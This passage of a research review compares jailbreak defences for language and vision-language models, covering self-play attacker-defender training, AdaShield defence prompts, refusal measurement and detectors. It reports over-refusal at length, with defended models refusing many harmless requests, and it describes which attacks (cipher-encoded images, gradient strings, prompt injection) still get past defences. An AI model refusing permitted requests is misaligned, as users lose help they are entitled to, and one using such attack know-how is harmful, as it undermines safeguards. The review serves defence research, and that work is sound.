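|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.8 | 44.0 | 71.0 |
| Harmless only | 64.9 | 42.9 | 72.6 |
| Harmless and JailbreakV | 60.0 | 39.7 | 69.0 |
| Harmless and ARMS | 64.5 | 40.5 | 71.7 |

The exception is MMMU-Pro, where the model trained on ARMS data lost 3.5 points, 2.4 more than the model trained on harmless data alone. On all three tests, it did better than the model trained on JailbreakV, the only other safety dataset in the comparison. The two datasets differ in their answers as well as their attacks, so the advantage could come from the varied search, the reasoning in the refusals, or both.

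### The case for training attacker and defender together

CEMMA updates the target, but its attacker is an off-the-shelf language model with fixed weights. Two text-only methods train the attacker and the target together. One of them, Self-RedTeam, which Liu and colleagues introduced along with their measurements of collapse, uses a single model that alternates between attacking and defending.

They describe training as a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. A reward model gives −1 to an unsafe answer and between 0 and 1 to a safe one, with 0 for a bare refusal. The defender tries to raise the expected reward r and the attacker tries to lower it:

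$$\min_{\pi_A}\max_{\pi_D}\;\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_A,\;d\sim\pi_D(\cdot\mid a)}\big[r(a,d)\big]$$

Here π_A is the attacker, π_D is the defender, a is a prompt and d is the answer. At a Nash equilibrium, neither side can do better by changing only its own behaviour. Liu and colleagues prove that a defender at such an equilibrium answers every possible prompt safely.

Suppose that at equilibrium some prompt still gets an unsafe answer. An attacker that always sent this prompt would push the reward down to −1. The equilibrium attacker must do at least as well, so the equilibrium reward must be −1. But a defender that refused everything would never get less than 0, so the defender could improve by switching to constant refusal, which contradicts the assumption of equilibrium.

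Each step depends on an assumption that may not hold in practice. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem describes an equilibrium and doesn't guarantee that training reaches one. "Safe" also means safe according to the reward model, so the guarantee includes the reward model's mistakes. Finally, the theorem assumes the attacker can send any prompt, whereas a real attacker sends only what a language model is likely to write.

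The premise about refusal also conflicts with the actual training, which rewards the defender for answering harmless requests to prevent constant refusal. Liu and colleagues interpret this as the same game with a restricted set of defenders, and say the theorem still applies. But the proof relies on a defender that refuses everything, and the restriction rules that defender out. The proof would then need another defender that is always safe and also answers harmless requests, and the training is supposed to settle whether a model can behave that way.

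The evidence for joint training is therefore mostly experimental. On Qwen2.5-14B, disguised harmful prompts from the WildJailbreak collection succeeded 74.2% of the time before training. Reinforcement learning on fixed attacks lowered this to 50.5%, and self-play lowered it to 37.2%, with the same kind of ordinary training data mixed in. Even with self-play, the model remained far from the safety that the theorem describes.

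### Should the two sides share weights and rewards?

*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) objects to this design's use of shared weights for the attacker and defender because, it argues, a model that can write harmful attacks when prompted is necessarily unsafe as a defender. It also objects to the zero-sum reward, which it says makes the attacker's task too easy. If an attack makes the defender produce gibberish, the attacker wins without having found a safety problem, because the defender has neither answered helpfully nor refused well.

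AdvGame trains the attacker and defender as separate models and changes the attacker's goal. The attacker is rewarded when the defender complies with a harmful request or deflects a harmless one. It therefore has to make the defender mistake one kind of request for the other, which gibberish can't do. The judge compares two answers and picks the better one rather than scoring each separately, and both models learn from these choices with a version of DPO. A slowly changing average of each model's weights generates the training texts, which makes training more stable.

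Paulus and colleagues tested versions of AdvGame on Qwen2.5-7B against fixed sets of disguised harmful prompts. The table gives the ASR in per cent.

| Training | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.6 | 69.6 | 36.3 |
| Self-RedTeam | 16.8 | 41.1 | 36.3 |
| AdvGame with separate scores and ordinary reinforcement learning | 14.9 | 22.3 | 31.7 |
| AdvGame | 4.7 | 8.5 | 10.3 |
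| AdvGame without training the attacker to jailbreak | 5.1 | 16.6 | 15.0 |
| AdvGame with separate scores | 14.1 | 30.8 | 20.7 |
| AdvGame without averaged weights | 19.9 | 49.5 | 25.0 |

The setup in the third row is the closest to Self-RedTeam, but it uses separate models and the new attacker goal. It did much better than Self-RedTeam on WildJailbreak and only slightly better on the other two benchmarks, which gives the two objections moderate support. Averaging the weights and comparing answers with each other account for more of AdvGame's advantage. Training the attacker also helped, roughly halving the ASR on WildJailbreak, but a fixed attacker came close to the full method on HarmBench. A developer with limited compute might gain more from a better judge than from a better attacker.

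AdvGame is also weaker against meaningless strings than against readable prompts, the opposite of a gradient-trained defence. When Paulus and colleagues ran new attacks on the trained model, PAIR, which writes readable prompts, succeeded 7.2% of the time, compared with 37.2% against Self-RedTeam. GCG, which produces meaningless strings, succeeded 25.3% of the time, slightly more than its 23.4% against Self-RedTeam. AdvGame's attacker has to stay close to natural language, so its search never produces such strings.

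### Joint training with images

Multimodal versions of joint training exist, though there is less evidence for them on jailbreaks than there is for text versions. One is Secure Tug-of-War (Dai and colleagues, 2025). *Dynamic Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Multimodal Large Language Models* (Bao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites it as adversarial training against multimodal jailbreaks in which attack and defence improve in turns.

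Bao and colleagues' method, AOT, trains an image editor to mislead a vision-language model about what a picture shows, without using harmful requests. The editor receives its full reward if the model answers incorrectly and the objects in the question still look much the same. The model then trains on the edited images. After three rounds, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy on VStar, a test of fine visual detail, rose from 71.0% to 80.3%. Training on the unedited images alone raised it to 74.8%, which accounts for part of the gain.

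AOT also provides evidence against always training on the worst inputs found. Bao and colleagues keep an edited image only if the model answers correctly in three to seven of ten attempts. In the second round, this gave 77.3% on VStar. Training on only the hardest images gave 73.1%, no better than training on unedited ones. The model may learn nothing from an image it never gets right, because reinforcement learning needs some correct answers to reward.

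At a much larger scale, OpenAI's GPT-Red learned to attack by playing against several defenders that were training at the same time. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, mainly against prompt injection, in which a web page or file contains instructions that the user never gave. In some of the training tasks, the attacker could submit only a picture made with an image generator, so the search covered the image, which CEMMA leaves fixed. Wallace and colleagues say that GPT-Red has so far been trained less on images and jailbreaks than on other attacks.

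## Can searched defence prompts replace retraining?

*AdaShield* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) defends a model without changing its weights. It searches for instructions, called defence prompts, that stop attacks which have just succeeded. These prompts go before the user's input and tell the model to check for harm.

AdaShield takes its attacks from existing benchmarks and searches only for the defence prompt to put before the input, whereas adversarial training searches for worst-case inputs. But AdaShield needs no access to the model beyond its answers, so a developer can use it on a model available only as a web service.

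### The static prompt and its wording

The simpler of AdaShield's two versions is a single paragraph that Wang and colleagues wrote by hand and add to every input. In it, they tell the model to examine the image for harmful text or objects, because structure-based attacks hide the request there. They tell it to work step by step, looking at the image first and then at the image and the instruction together. They also give the exact reply to a harmful request, "I am sorry", and tell the model to carry out the instruction if nothing is wrong, so that it doesn't refuse everything.

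Wang and colleagues tested the first three ideas by changing the wording. The table shows the ASR (%) on FigStep and QR, the query-relevant images of MM-SafetyBench.

| Defence prompt | QR, CogVLM | QR, LLaVA-1.5-13B | FigStep, CogVLM | FigStep, LLaVA-1.5-13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6 | 75.8 | 85.2 | 70.5 |
| Full static prompt | 16.1 | 24.4 | 0 | 26.1 |
| Short check of the instruction | 52.0 | 39.6 | 16.0 | 53.6 |
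| Short check of the image | 46.8 | 39.3 | 11.6 | 41.9 |
| Careful look at the image only | 41.6 | 23.6 | 24.4 | 0.2 |
| Image and instruction together only | 39.4 | 24.6 | 0.2 | 11.6 |
| Both steps, no set reply | 74.7 | 64.6 | 80.8 | 62.1 |

Checking the image worked better than checking the instruction, though the two were practically equal against QR on LLaVA. The full prompt, which combines both checks, was clearly the best against QR on CogVLM. On LLaVA, however, either check alone did about as well as the full prompt against QR and much better against FigStep.

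Removing the set reply weakened the defence most, and the scoring may explain part of this. Wang and colleagues counted an answer as safe only if it contained a phrase from a list that includes "I am sorry", so a refusal that used none of the listed phrases would count as a jailbreak.

On MM-Vet, which tests models on ordinary image questions, LLaVA's score fell from 35.2 to 29.8 and CogVLM's from 45.9 to 14.3 when the defence prompt left out the sentence about carrying out harmless instructions.

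### How the search builds a pool of prompts

The static prompt did poorly on legal, financial and health questions, where a general warning about harm gives the model little to go on. The adaptive version therefore writes prompts for particular kinds of request. A text-only language model, Vicuna-13B, acts as the "defender" and writes the prompts, and the vision-language model is the target. The training attacks are 50 from FigStep and 156 from QR. For each one, the program goes through five steps:

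1. Send the attack to the target with the current defence prompt. If the answer is safe, go to step 5.
2. Give the failed prompt and the harmful answer to the defender, along with safety rules for that kind of request. The defender writes a new prompt and a reason for the change.
3. Send the attack again with the new prompt, and check the answer for refusal phrases.
4. If the attack still succeeds, return the new prompt and answer to the defender and repeat.
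5. Test the successful prompt on a small validation set of other attacks. Have GPT-4 rephrase the prompts that pass, and store the rephrased versions that also work.

The result is a pool of pairs, each consisting of an attack and the prompt that stopped it.

In their *Appendix For AdaShield*, Wang and colleagues say that a prompt passes step 5 if its attack success rate on the validation set is below a threshold α, which they set to 0.8. As written, this rule would admit a prompt that failed against three-quarters of the validation attacks. They also report that a higher α gave a better pool, though loosening the filter should make the pool worse. α may instead be the minimum share of attacks that a prompt must stop.

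The learned prompts can be very broad. One tells the model to begin its answer to any finance question with "I am sorry" and to offer no suggestions, although a disclaimer and a risk warning would have been enough to pass MM-SafetyBench.

### Choosing a prompt for each input

When a user sends an image and text, the program computes a CLIP embedding of each and joins the two. It compares the result with every stored attack by cosine similarity and uses the defence prompt stored with the closest one. If the highest similarity is below a threshold β, the program treats the request as harmless and adds no defence prompt.

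Let t and v be the embeddings of the user's text and image, and tᵢ and vᵢ those of the i-th stored attack. If each has been scaled to length 1, the similarity of the joined vectors is simply an average:

$$s_i=\tfrac{1}{2}\big(\cos(t,t_i)+\cos(v,v_i)\big)$$

Wang and colleagues set the threshold β to 0.7. FigStep uses the same typed instruction with every image, so the text part of the similarity between two FigStep attacks is 1, and the image part only has to exceed 0.4. An ordinary question about a photograph shares neither the wording nor the layout and will usually fall below the threshold. The retrieval may therefore work largely by recognising the template of a known attack, which is weak evidence of how it treats a harmless request in the same format.

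Raising β increased both the MM-Vet score and the ASR, since fewer inputs of either kind received a prompt.

### The original results, by two measures

Wang and colleagues tested three models that were current at the time. The table gives ASRs in per cent, measured by matching refusal phrases (before the slash) and by a language model acting as judge (after the slash).

| Model | Defence | QR | FigStep | MM-Vet |
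|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | None | 75.8 / 67.7 | 70.5 / 87.2 | 36.8 |
| | Static | 24.4 / 20.6 | 26.1 / 35.6 | 35.2 |
| | Adaptive | 15.2 / 15.4 | 10.5 / 22.3 | 36.3 |
| CogVLM | None | 83.6 / 71.8 | 85.2 / 62.7 | 50.0 |
| | Static | 16.1 / 9.1 | 0 / 0 | 45.9 |
| | Adaptive | 1.4 / 1.4 | 0 / 0 | 51.0 |
| MiniGPT-v2-13B | None | 65.8 / 23.9 | 95.7 / 3.3 | 14.8 |
| | Static | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 1.4 |
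| | Adaptive | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 13.9 |

On LLaVA and CogVLM, the adaptive prompts stopped most attacks and barely lowered MM-Vet scores. The static prompt's zero attack success rates on MiniGPT-v2 are much weaker evidence of a useful defence, because the model's MM-Vet score of 1.4 means that it had practically stopped answering questions.

FigStep's measured success rate against the undefended MiniGPT-v2 depended heavily on the scoring method. It was 95.7% by phrase matching but 3.3% according to the judge, and by the judge's measure there was hardly anything to defend against. Phrase matching counts any answer without a refusal phrase as a successful attack, even if the answer is confused or off topic. Weng and colleagues observed such answers in MMJ-Bench, where InstructBLIP just repeated the printed text and MiniGPT-4 replied that it couldn't generate images. MiniGPT-v2 may have failed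 in a similar way.

Phrase matching can also hide harmful answers. The list has about 40 entries, including "avoid", "regret" and "Hello!", and instructions for a crime could easily contain "avoid". This may be why the judge counted more successful FigStep attacks on LLaVA than phrase matching did. With the adaptive prompts in place, the judge's figure was still 22.3%, about twice the phrase-matching figure.

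The search uses phrase matching in step 3, and the defender's instructions call for answers that begin with "I am sorry". AdaShield therefore optimises the measure that Wang and colleagues mainly use to evaluate it. However, it also improved on the static prompt when the judge scored the answers. On LLaVA, the judge's ASR fell from 20.6% to 15.4% on QR and from 35.6% to 22.3% on FigStep.

Model judges also make mistakes. The one in AdaShield received the answer and the safety rules but not the user's question, so it could not check whether the answer dealt with the request. *Structured Visual Narratives Undermine Safety Alignment in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Tan, Hu and Lee, 2026) compared a majority vote of automatic judges with human labels on 2,869 answers. For harmful requests, the vote missed 18% of the harmful answers and wrongly flagged 10% of the others. It did much worse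 on harmless requests about sensitive subjects, where it flagged 352 of 1,435 answers as harmful and people flagged 45. The reported error rates imply that only about 26 of those 352 were harmful.

### What the search and the retrieval contribute

The search does improve on its starting prompt. With only the version that had no set reply, LLaVA had an ASR of 64.6% on QR and 62.1% on FigStep. When Wang and colleagues started the search from that version, the finished pool lowered these rates to 17.7% and 11.6%. Starting from the full static prompt gave only slightly lower rates, 15.2% and 10.5%.

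Most of the safety gain over the static prompt comes from having better prompts rather than from matching them to the input. With prompts drawn at random from the same pool, the ASR on LLaVA was 18.2% on QR and 11.7% on FigStep. The main benefit of retrieval is probably the threshold, which lets ordinary questions through without any prompt.

A prompt pool built for one model only partly protects another. With LLaVA's pool, CogVLM had an attack success rate of 7.3% on QR, compared with 16.1% with the static prompt and 1.4% with its own pool. CogVLM's pool barely improved on the static prompt for LLaVA, lowering the rate from 24.4% to 22.3% on QR and from 26.1% to 25.4% on FigStep. A developer who replaces the model will therefore probably need to run the search again.

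Wang and colleagues also split QR into plainly harmful subjects, such as fraud and malware, and harder ones, such as legal advice, privacy and politics. A pool built only from the plainly harmful subjects left an ASR of 27.4% on the harder ones, compared with 16.8% for a pool built from both. A pool built only from the harder subjects had a slightly lower overall ASR than the pool built from both, at 14.6% against 15.2%.

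The defence prompts add little time. On LLaVA, answering a harmless query took an average of 1.76 seconds without a defence, 1.82 with the adaptive prompt and 2.78 with the static one. For harmful queries, the average fell from 9.40 seconds to 1.46 with the adaptive prompt and 2.02 with the static one, because a refusal is much shorter than a set of instructions.

### Later tests against structure-based attacks

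Wang and colleagues designed AdaShield only for structure-based attacks and left perturbation attacks to future work. Weng and colleagues kept to this scope in MMJ-Bench, testing AdaShield's static and adaptive prompts against FigStep, MM-SafetyBench and HADES, which combines printed words with a harmful picture and an optimised perturbation. The average ASR over six models fell from 22–26% to 3–7% with the static prompt and to 1–3% with the adaptive one.

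Safety fine-tuning on VLGuard did better than the adaptive prompts on the two LLaVA models, where it stopped every attack. It did far worse on Qwen-VL, where FigStep succeeded 33% of the time after fine-tuning, compared with 0% with the adaptive prompts.

The effect on ordinary performance was less predictable than in the original tests. With the adaptive version, LLaVA-1.5-7B's MM-Vet score fell by half, from 30.6 to 15.2, although Weng and colleagues describe the effect on utility as minimal to positive. That description fits the other five models better. LLaVA-1.6 rose from 30.5 to 37.2, and Qwen-VL stayed at about 49. Some ordinary questions may well have received defence prompts, because the scores should hardly have changed if the threshold had prevented this.

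*OmniSafeBench-MM* (Jia, Liao and colleagues, 2025) tested the static prompt on GPT-4o, whose weights are not public. The prompt cut FigStep's ASR from 9.7% to 1.3%, and that of HIMRD, which divides the harmful intent between image and text, from 12.9% to 1.4%. But it cut the ASR of MML, which encodes the request so that the model has to decode it, only from 56.6% to 37.9%. An instruction to look for harmful text can't help much if the image contains none until the model has decoded it. Jia and colleagues don't report how often GPT-4o refused harmless requests under this defence.

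### Caution or recognition?

MM-Vet's everyday questions are a weak test of over-refusal because they look nothing like attacks. Newer studies use harmless requests that seem suspicious, and AdaShield looks considerably worse on these.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Aware Contrastive Decoding for Contextual Safety in Multimodal Large Language Models*, tested the adaptive version on MOSSBench, a set of 300 harmless requests with images that might appear risky. Refusals rose from 7% to 27% on LLaVA-1.6-7B and from 24% to 37% on Qwen3-VL-32B. (The three categories behind the LLaVA figure average 25%, so the total may contain a small error.)

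They also used MSSBench, which pairs the same question with a safe and an unsafe scene. The model should answer in the safe scene and decline or warn in the unsafe one. In conversation, AdaShield raised LLaVA's accuracy on unsafe scenes from 2.5% to 16.2% and lowered it on safe scenes from 99.5% to 85.8%. The average stayed at 51.0%, about what a model would score by answering everything. The changes were much larger when Qwen3-VL had to decide on physical actions. Its accuracy rose from 11% to 84% on unsafe scenes and fell from 94% to 29% on safe ones, and the average rose by only four points. In both cases, the prompts mostly made the model more cautious and did little to help it tell safe scenes from unsafe ones.

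Results were more favourable in conversations. In *MTMCS-Bench*, Liu, Kim and colleagues (2026) used three-turn dialogues and had a judge rate the answers from 1 to 5. In one type of dialogue, the user states a harmful aim at the start and then asks questions that would be innocent on their own. With AdaShield, Qwen3-VL-8B's safety rating on these dialogues rose from 2.87 to 3.89, while its helpfulness in the matching harmless dialogues stayed at about 3.65. But the model became worse at recognising the user's intent in the unsafe dialogues, with its accuracy at picking the intent from four options falling from 76% to 51%.

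The highest refusal figures come from Tan and colleagues, who placed requests inside three-panel comics. AdaShield reduced the success of harmful comics on most of their 20 models, although the Gemini models remained vulnerable. AdaShield and another defence they tested also raised the refusal rate for harmless requests by more than 80 points on five open models, including Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-VL-8B. That rate combines several comic versions of each request, so it overstates how often a model would refuse a single comic. Still, some smaller models answered "I am sorry" to a comic about how to introduce yourself.

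*SARSteer* (2025) reports that defence prompts also made audio models refuse borderline but harmless requests, though this barely affected their scores on a general benchmark.

### AdaShield against CEMMA on the same model

Shi and colleagues compared AdaShield with CEMMA, which fine-tunes the model on evolved attacks. They tested both on Qwen3-VL-8B, using attacks from outside CEMMA's training search, and counted refusals of harmless requests from VLGuard. All figures are in per cent.

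| Defence | ASR on unseen attacks | Refusals of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.90 | 2.50 |
| AdaShield | 2.50 | 20.00 |
| Fine-tuning on fixed attacks | 7.69 | 0 |
| Fine-tuning on fixed attacks, with AdaShield | 1.25 | 40.00 |
| CEMMA | 2.53 | 0 |
| CEMMA, with AdaShield | 1.25 | 7.50 |

AdaShield and CEMMA stopped about the same share of attacks, but only AdaShield made the model refuse many harmless requests. The percentages are consistent with roughly 80 attacks and 40 harmless requests. If so, two attacks succeeded against each method and one against the two combined, which is too small a difference to be meaningful. The model would also have refused eight harmless requests with AdaShield and none with CEMMA, a difference too large to put down to chance.

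The test favours CEMMA in two ways. Its model had been trained on harmless VLGuard requests much like those in the refusal test. Shi and colleagues also applied AdaShield as a system prompt, a standing instruction for the whole conversation. They don't name the version, but applying it this way suggests they used the static prompt, which has no threshold for exempting harmless inputs. The adaptive version might have caused fewer refusals.

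### When a prompt is the better choice

A defence prompt is the obvious choice for a company that builds a product on someone else's model and can't retrain it. It also suits a developer who has just learned of a new structure-based attack. The static prompt needs no training data, the adaptive search used about 200 attacks, and either can be in place before a training run has finished. If the prompt causes too many refusals, the developer can remove it. It works best for a service whose ordinary requests look very different from known attacks, because the threshold can then exempt most of those requests.

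The case for a defence prompt is much weaker when a model's weights are downloadable, since anyone who runs the model can leave the prompt out. An attacker with the weights can also optimise an image with the prompt in place. AdaShield's original results don't show how well it would resist such an image, because they come from FigStep and QR, which are fixed collections. Retraining is also preferable where many users ask legitimate questions about medicine, law or security, because a cautious prompt is most likely to make the model refuse questions on those subjects.

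A developer who can retrain a model may still want a defence prompt as a second layer, but has to measure refusals again after adding it, because a model that passed the refusal test before may now fail it badly. In Shi and colleagues' test, fine-tuning on fixed attacks caused no refusals, the AdaShield prompt alone caused a 20% refusal rate, and the two together caused 40%.

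## Do trained models recognise risky inputs better, or only refuse more?

A model's ASR can fall because it distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones better, or because it refuses more requests of every kind. Safety fine-tuning and defence prompts often have the second effect. The evidence on adversarial training leans towards better recognition, but it is limited because most of the tests use harmless requests that look nothing like attacks.

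### The same ASR from two different models

Suppose a model gives each request a suspicion score and refuses those above a threshold. The scores of harmless and harmful requests form two bell curves of equal width, with the harmful curve centred on a higher score. The separation is the distance between the two averages, in standard deviations. Better recognition increases the separation, whereas lowering the threshold makes the model refuse more attacks and more harmless requests without changing the separation.

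| Model | Harmful requests refused (hits) | Harmless requests refused (false alarms) | ASR | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50% | 2% | 50% | 2.1 |
| Lower threshold | 95% | 34% | 5% | 2.1 |
| Better recognition | 95% | 2% | 5% | 3.7 |

If every harmful request that gets past the threshold receives a harmful answer, the last two models have the same ASR and differ only in their false alarms.

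False alarms, or refusals of harmless requests, matter more in real use than on a benchmark because most real requests are harmless. Suppose 1 request in 1,000 is harmful, and a model refuses 98% of harmful requests and 5% of harmless ones. Out of a million requests, it refuses 980 of the 1,000 harmful ones and 49,950 of the 999,000 harmless ones, so about 2% of its refusals are correct. If it refused all 1,000 harmful requests, the figure would still be about 2%. For half of its refusals to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.1%.

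On a benchmark with equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, 95% of the same model's refusals would be correct. A developer may still accept many needless refusals, since one usually does far less damage than a harmful answer. But to make that choice, the developer needs to know how often they occur.

### Jailbreak defences as classifiers

Long, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Jailbreak Defenses Work and Ensemble?*, tested whether 28 defences and combinations of defences for LLaVA-1.5 helped the model recognise risky inputs or only made it refuse more. They showed the model a request, asked it to choose between complying and refusing, and read off the probability of each choice. They did this twice, swapping the option labels the second time, and averaged the results.

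The researchers then compared each defended model with the original. They called the effect a safety shift if the refusal probability rose for harmful and harmless requests alike, and harmfulness discrimination if the two sets of probabilities moved apart. Defence prompts and further training mostly produced a safety shift. Discrimination came from having the model first describe the image or state the user's intention, then answer with that text in its context. Adding random noise to the input did little. Three other vision-language models and a text-only Llama model showed the same pattern.

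A model's stated refusals imperfectly predict its actual ones. Across the defences, the rank correlation between the two was 0.59, and the models refused more often when asked to judge a request than when asked to answer it. The actual answers are therefore better evidence. The table gives refusal rates for LLaVA-1.5-7B on 196 harmful requests and 240 harmless but risky-looking ones from MOSSBench. The separation is calculated from these rates under the bell-curve assumption above.

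| Defence | Effect in the choice test | Harmful refused | Harmless refused | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 14% | 3% | 0.8 |
| AdaShield's static prompt | Shift | 32% | 4% | 1.3 |
| DPO | Shift | 28% | 3% | 1.3 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on SPA-VL | Shift | 50% | 12% | 1.2 |
| Image description first | Discrimination | 21% | 2% | 1.2 |
| Statement of intention first | Discrimination | 20% | 1% | 1.5 |
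| Fine-tuning on VLGuard and ordinary data | – | 76% | 42% | 0.9 |
| Fine-tuning on VLGuard alone | – | 90% | 79% | 0.5 |

Each separation has a standard error of roughly 0.2 because there were so few requests, so the differences among the five defences in the middle of the table may be due to chance. The "shift" defences distinguished harmful from harmless requests in their actual answers about as well as the "discrimination" defences did.

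The model trained on VLGuard alone is the clear case of one that only refuses more. It caught 90% of the harmful requests, but it separated harmful from harmless requests no better than the undefended model did. On MM-SafetyBench it refused every harmful request and 91% of the harmless ones. Adding 5,000 ordinary examples to the training data lowered refusals of harmless requests to 57%, and of harmful ones only to 97%. A model trained on SPA-VL, which contains discussions of safety as well as refusals, refused far fewer requests of both kinds, so the training answers seem to matter as much as the training method.

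Combining two defences that lower the threshold for refusal lowers it further. On LLaVA-1.5-13B, adding AdaShield's static prompt to the model fine-tuned on SPA-VL raised refusals of harmful MOSSBench requests from 49% to 74%, and of harmless ones from 12% to 38%. None of the 28 defences trains on attacks found by automatic search, so these results are only a baseline for adversarial training.

### Why refusals spread to harmless requests

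Several 2026 studies of text-only models suggest how safety training can lead models to refuse harmless prompts. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on harmful prompts and refusals raised the defence success rate above 90% on two models, but the models also refused more than 20% of prompts that merely sounded toxic. Its explanation is that an update that makes a model more likely to refuse one prompt also makes it more likely to refuse any prompt it represents similarly.

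According to *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026), models also learn to refuse in response to harmless cues that happen to appear in the harmful training prompts. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) splits each safe answer into a refusal sentence and an explanation, and finds that the refusal sentence contributes significantly to false refusals. These accounts may be incomplete, since *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) notes that existing remedies do little to explain why models trained on correct labels still refuse harmless questions.

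Adversarial training could have the same problem. If every training image with printed text is paired with a refusal, the model can learn to treat the print itself as a cue to refuse. The same can happen with the pixel patterns that PGD produces. ADPO runs both risks because most of its experiments pair printed requests and attacked images with one stock apology.

### Where attacked requests lie inside the model

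Weng and colleagues looked for signs of better recognition in the model's internal states. For each request, they took LLaVA-1.5's last hidden state, a vector of thousands of numbers, and reduced it to a point on a plot using principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most.

The ADPO study plotted the models' internal representations of harmful and harmless reference prompts of similar format and length, a set of HarmBench requests, and the same requests under two white-box image attacks. In the original model, the reference prompts formed two clusters, and the HarmBench requests lay near the harmful one. The attacks moved the requests towards the harmless cluster. After training with ADPO, or with either of its two parts alone, the attacked requests again lay near the harmful cluster. After supervised fine-tuning they did not, which fits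 that model's high attack success rate under the same kind of attack.

The plot suggests that the attacks work by making harmful requests resemble harmless ones in the model's hidden states, and that adversarial training counteracts this. But the plot omits most of the information in those states, so two groups that overlap in it may be far apart in other directions. Distance in the plot also doesn't measure how often the model refuses. Most importantly, the plot includes no harmless requests with attacked images, and a model that had learned to refuse any perturbed image would move the attacked HarmBench requests in the same way.

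Changing a model's internal states can show more than plotting them. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MMALIGNER*, took 50 harmless image requests for each of four models and pushed the internal state at one layer along the direction from harmless texts to refused harmful texts. The models then refused 68% to 92% of the requests. A push of the same size in the opposite direction led to refusal rates of 0% to 8%, and one at right angles led to rates of 0% to 18%. Position along this direction therefore helps cause refusal, whether or not the request is harmful. If ADPO moves attacked requests along a similar direction, that would explain why the model refuses them, but it wouldn't prove that the model has recognised the harm.

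When the four models answered harmful image requests, a judge found that 83% to 98% of the answers dealt at least partly with the harmful aim. The models had usually understood what the user wanted but failed to refuse, so understanding the request may not be the main difficulty.

Weng and colleagues also measured false alarms directly, as the share of harmless MM-Vet questions that the model treats as harmful. They plotted this false-harm rate together with ASR for different values of α, the weight on ordinary examples during adversarial training of the reference model, and chose α near the point where the two curves crossed. The curves have separate vertical scales, so rescaling one axis would move the crossing. The crossing therefore has no special meaning as a balance between safety and usefulness.

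The chosen α was 30 for LLaVA-1.5 and 0.6 for LLaVA-1.6, so a developer would probably have to retune it for each new model. MM-Vet's questions look nothing like attacks, so a stronger test would run the same image search on matched pairs of harmful and harmless requests and count how often the model refuses each kind.

### When an apology counts as a defence

In *The VLLM Safety Paradox*, Guo, Jiao and colleagues (2024) asked why models that are easy to attack also seem easy to defend, and attributed this partly to over-caution. Models protected by VLGuard fine-tuning or AdaShield's static prompt often refused both to caption harmless images and to answer MM-SafetyBench questions reworded to remove the harmful content. Some of the reworded questions made no sense without their original images, so the increase in refusals over the undefended model is more informative than the refusal rate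 itself.

The answer also depends on how safety is measured. Guo and colleagues compared keyword matching with Llama Guard, a language model trained to classify content as safe or unsafe. They measured agreement between the two using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Most values were near zero or negative, so a defence can look strong by one measure and weak by the other.

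Researchers then built a fake defence by telling models to apologise after answering. The attack success rate on FigStep, measured by keyword matching, fell almost to zero. On MM-Vet, InternVL2 appeared to refuse every question, but its accuracy dropped only slightly because it was still answering them. Keyword matching had counted the apologies as refusals for both harmful and harmless requests.

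Keyword matching can also miss real refusals. When Guo and colleagues gave the text model Qwen2.5 captions of the images, its measured attack success rate on one part of VLGuard rose from 11% to 80%. They read the answers and found that the model had often declined harmful requests in words that weren't on the keyword list. Long and colleagues also used keywords to measure refusal rates on MOSSBench, which is another reason to trust only the large differences among those rates.

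### Separate detectors and abstention

A developer can also use a separate model to recognise risky requests. Guo and colleagues had a text-only Llama 3.1 model judge each request and passed it to LLaVA only if it seemed safe. On VLGuard, this gave a better balance of safety and helpfulness than fine-tuning LLaVA.

The detector did much better when its instructions named the kind of harm to look for, which a real service wouldn't know in advance. With that hint, the attack success rate on FigStep fell from 26% to 8% for the 8-billion-parameter version. On MM-SafetyBench's combined images, the rate was still 42% with both the hint and a caption of the image.

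Researchers could train such a detector on searched attacks, but they more often use the attacks to train the answering model itself. *Secure Tug-of-War (SecTOW)* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses reinforcement learning to train one vision-language model to write harmful questions about images and another, the defender, to resist them. It keeps only the questions that succeed in at least half of repeated attempts and mixes them with an equal number of ordinary requests. The defender receives a reward of 1 for refusing a harmful request or answering a harmless one, and 0 otherwise.

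When attacks and ordinary requests are equally common, a model that refuses everything or answers everything gets an average reward of 0.5. The defender can do better only by telling them apart. But the ordinary requests come from general datasets, so it might learn to separate attacks from everyday questions without learning to recognise harmless requests that look suspicious. The reward also relies on keywords to detect refusals.

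Detectors also miss some attacks. *Securing Multimodal AI through Internal Information Decomposition* (2026) compares several defences. ECSO cut FigStep's attack success rate to about 10% but did little against attacks carried mainly by text. Llama Guard 4 handled single-modality attacks very well but struggled with requests disguised by a cipher. The paper's own detector, FlowGuard, performed best overall. Attackers can also trigger false alarms. In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (2026), Shi, Yin and colleagues made four detectors reject harmless images in up to 84% of attempts.

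Villani, Maljkovic and colleagues (2024) built Multi-Shield for image classifiers, not chat models (*Robust image classification with multi-modal large language models*). A classifier names the object in a picture, and CLIP separately picks the best match from captions such as "Picture of a parrot". If the two disagree, the system gives no answer.

The table shows results in per cent for three classifiers, with pixel changes of up to 8/255. An abstention counts as a success under attack but as an error on clean images. The adaptive attack is designed to make the classifier and CLIP output the same wrong object.

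| Classifier | Clean, alone | Clean, with Multi-Shield | Attacked, alone | Attacked, with Multi-Shield | Adaptive attack on Multi-Shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 94.8 | 92.7 | 0 | 91.8 | 20.4 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarially trained | 89.7 | 87.8 | 59.9 | 92.0 | 63.6 |
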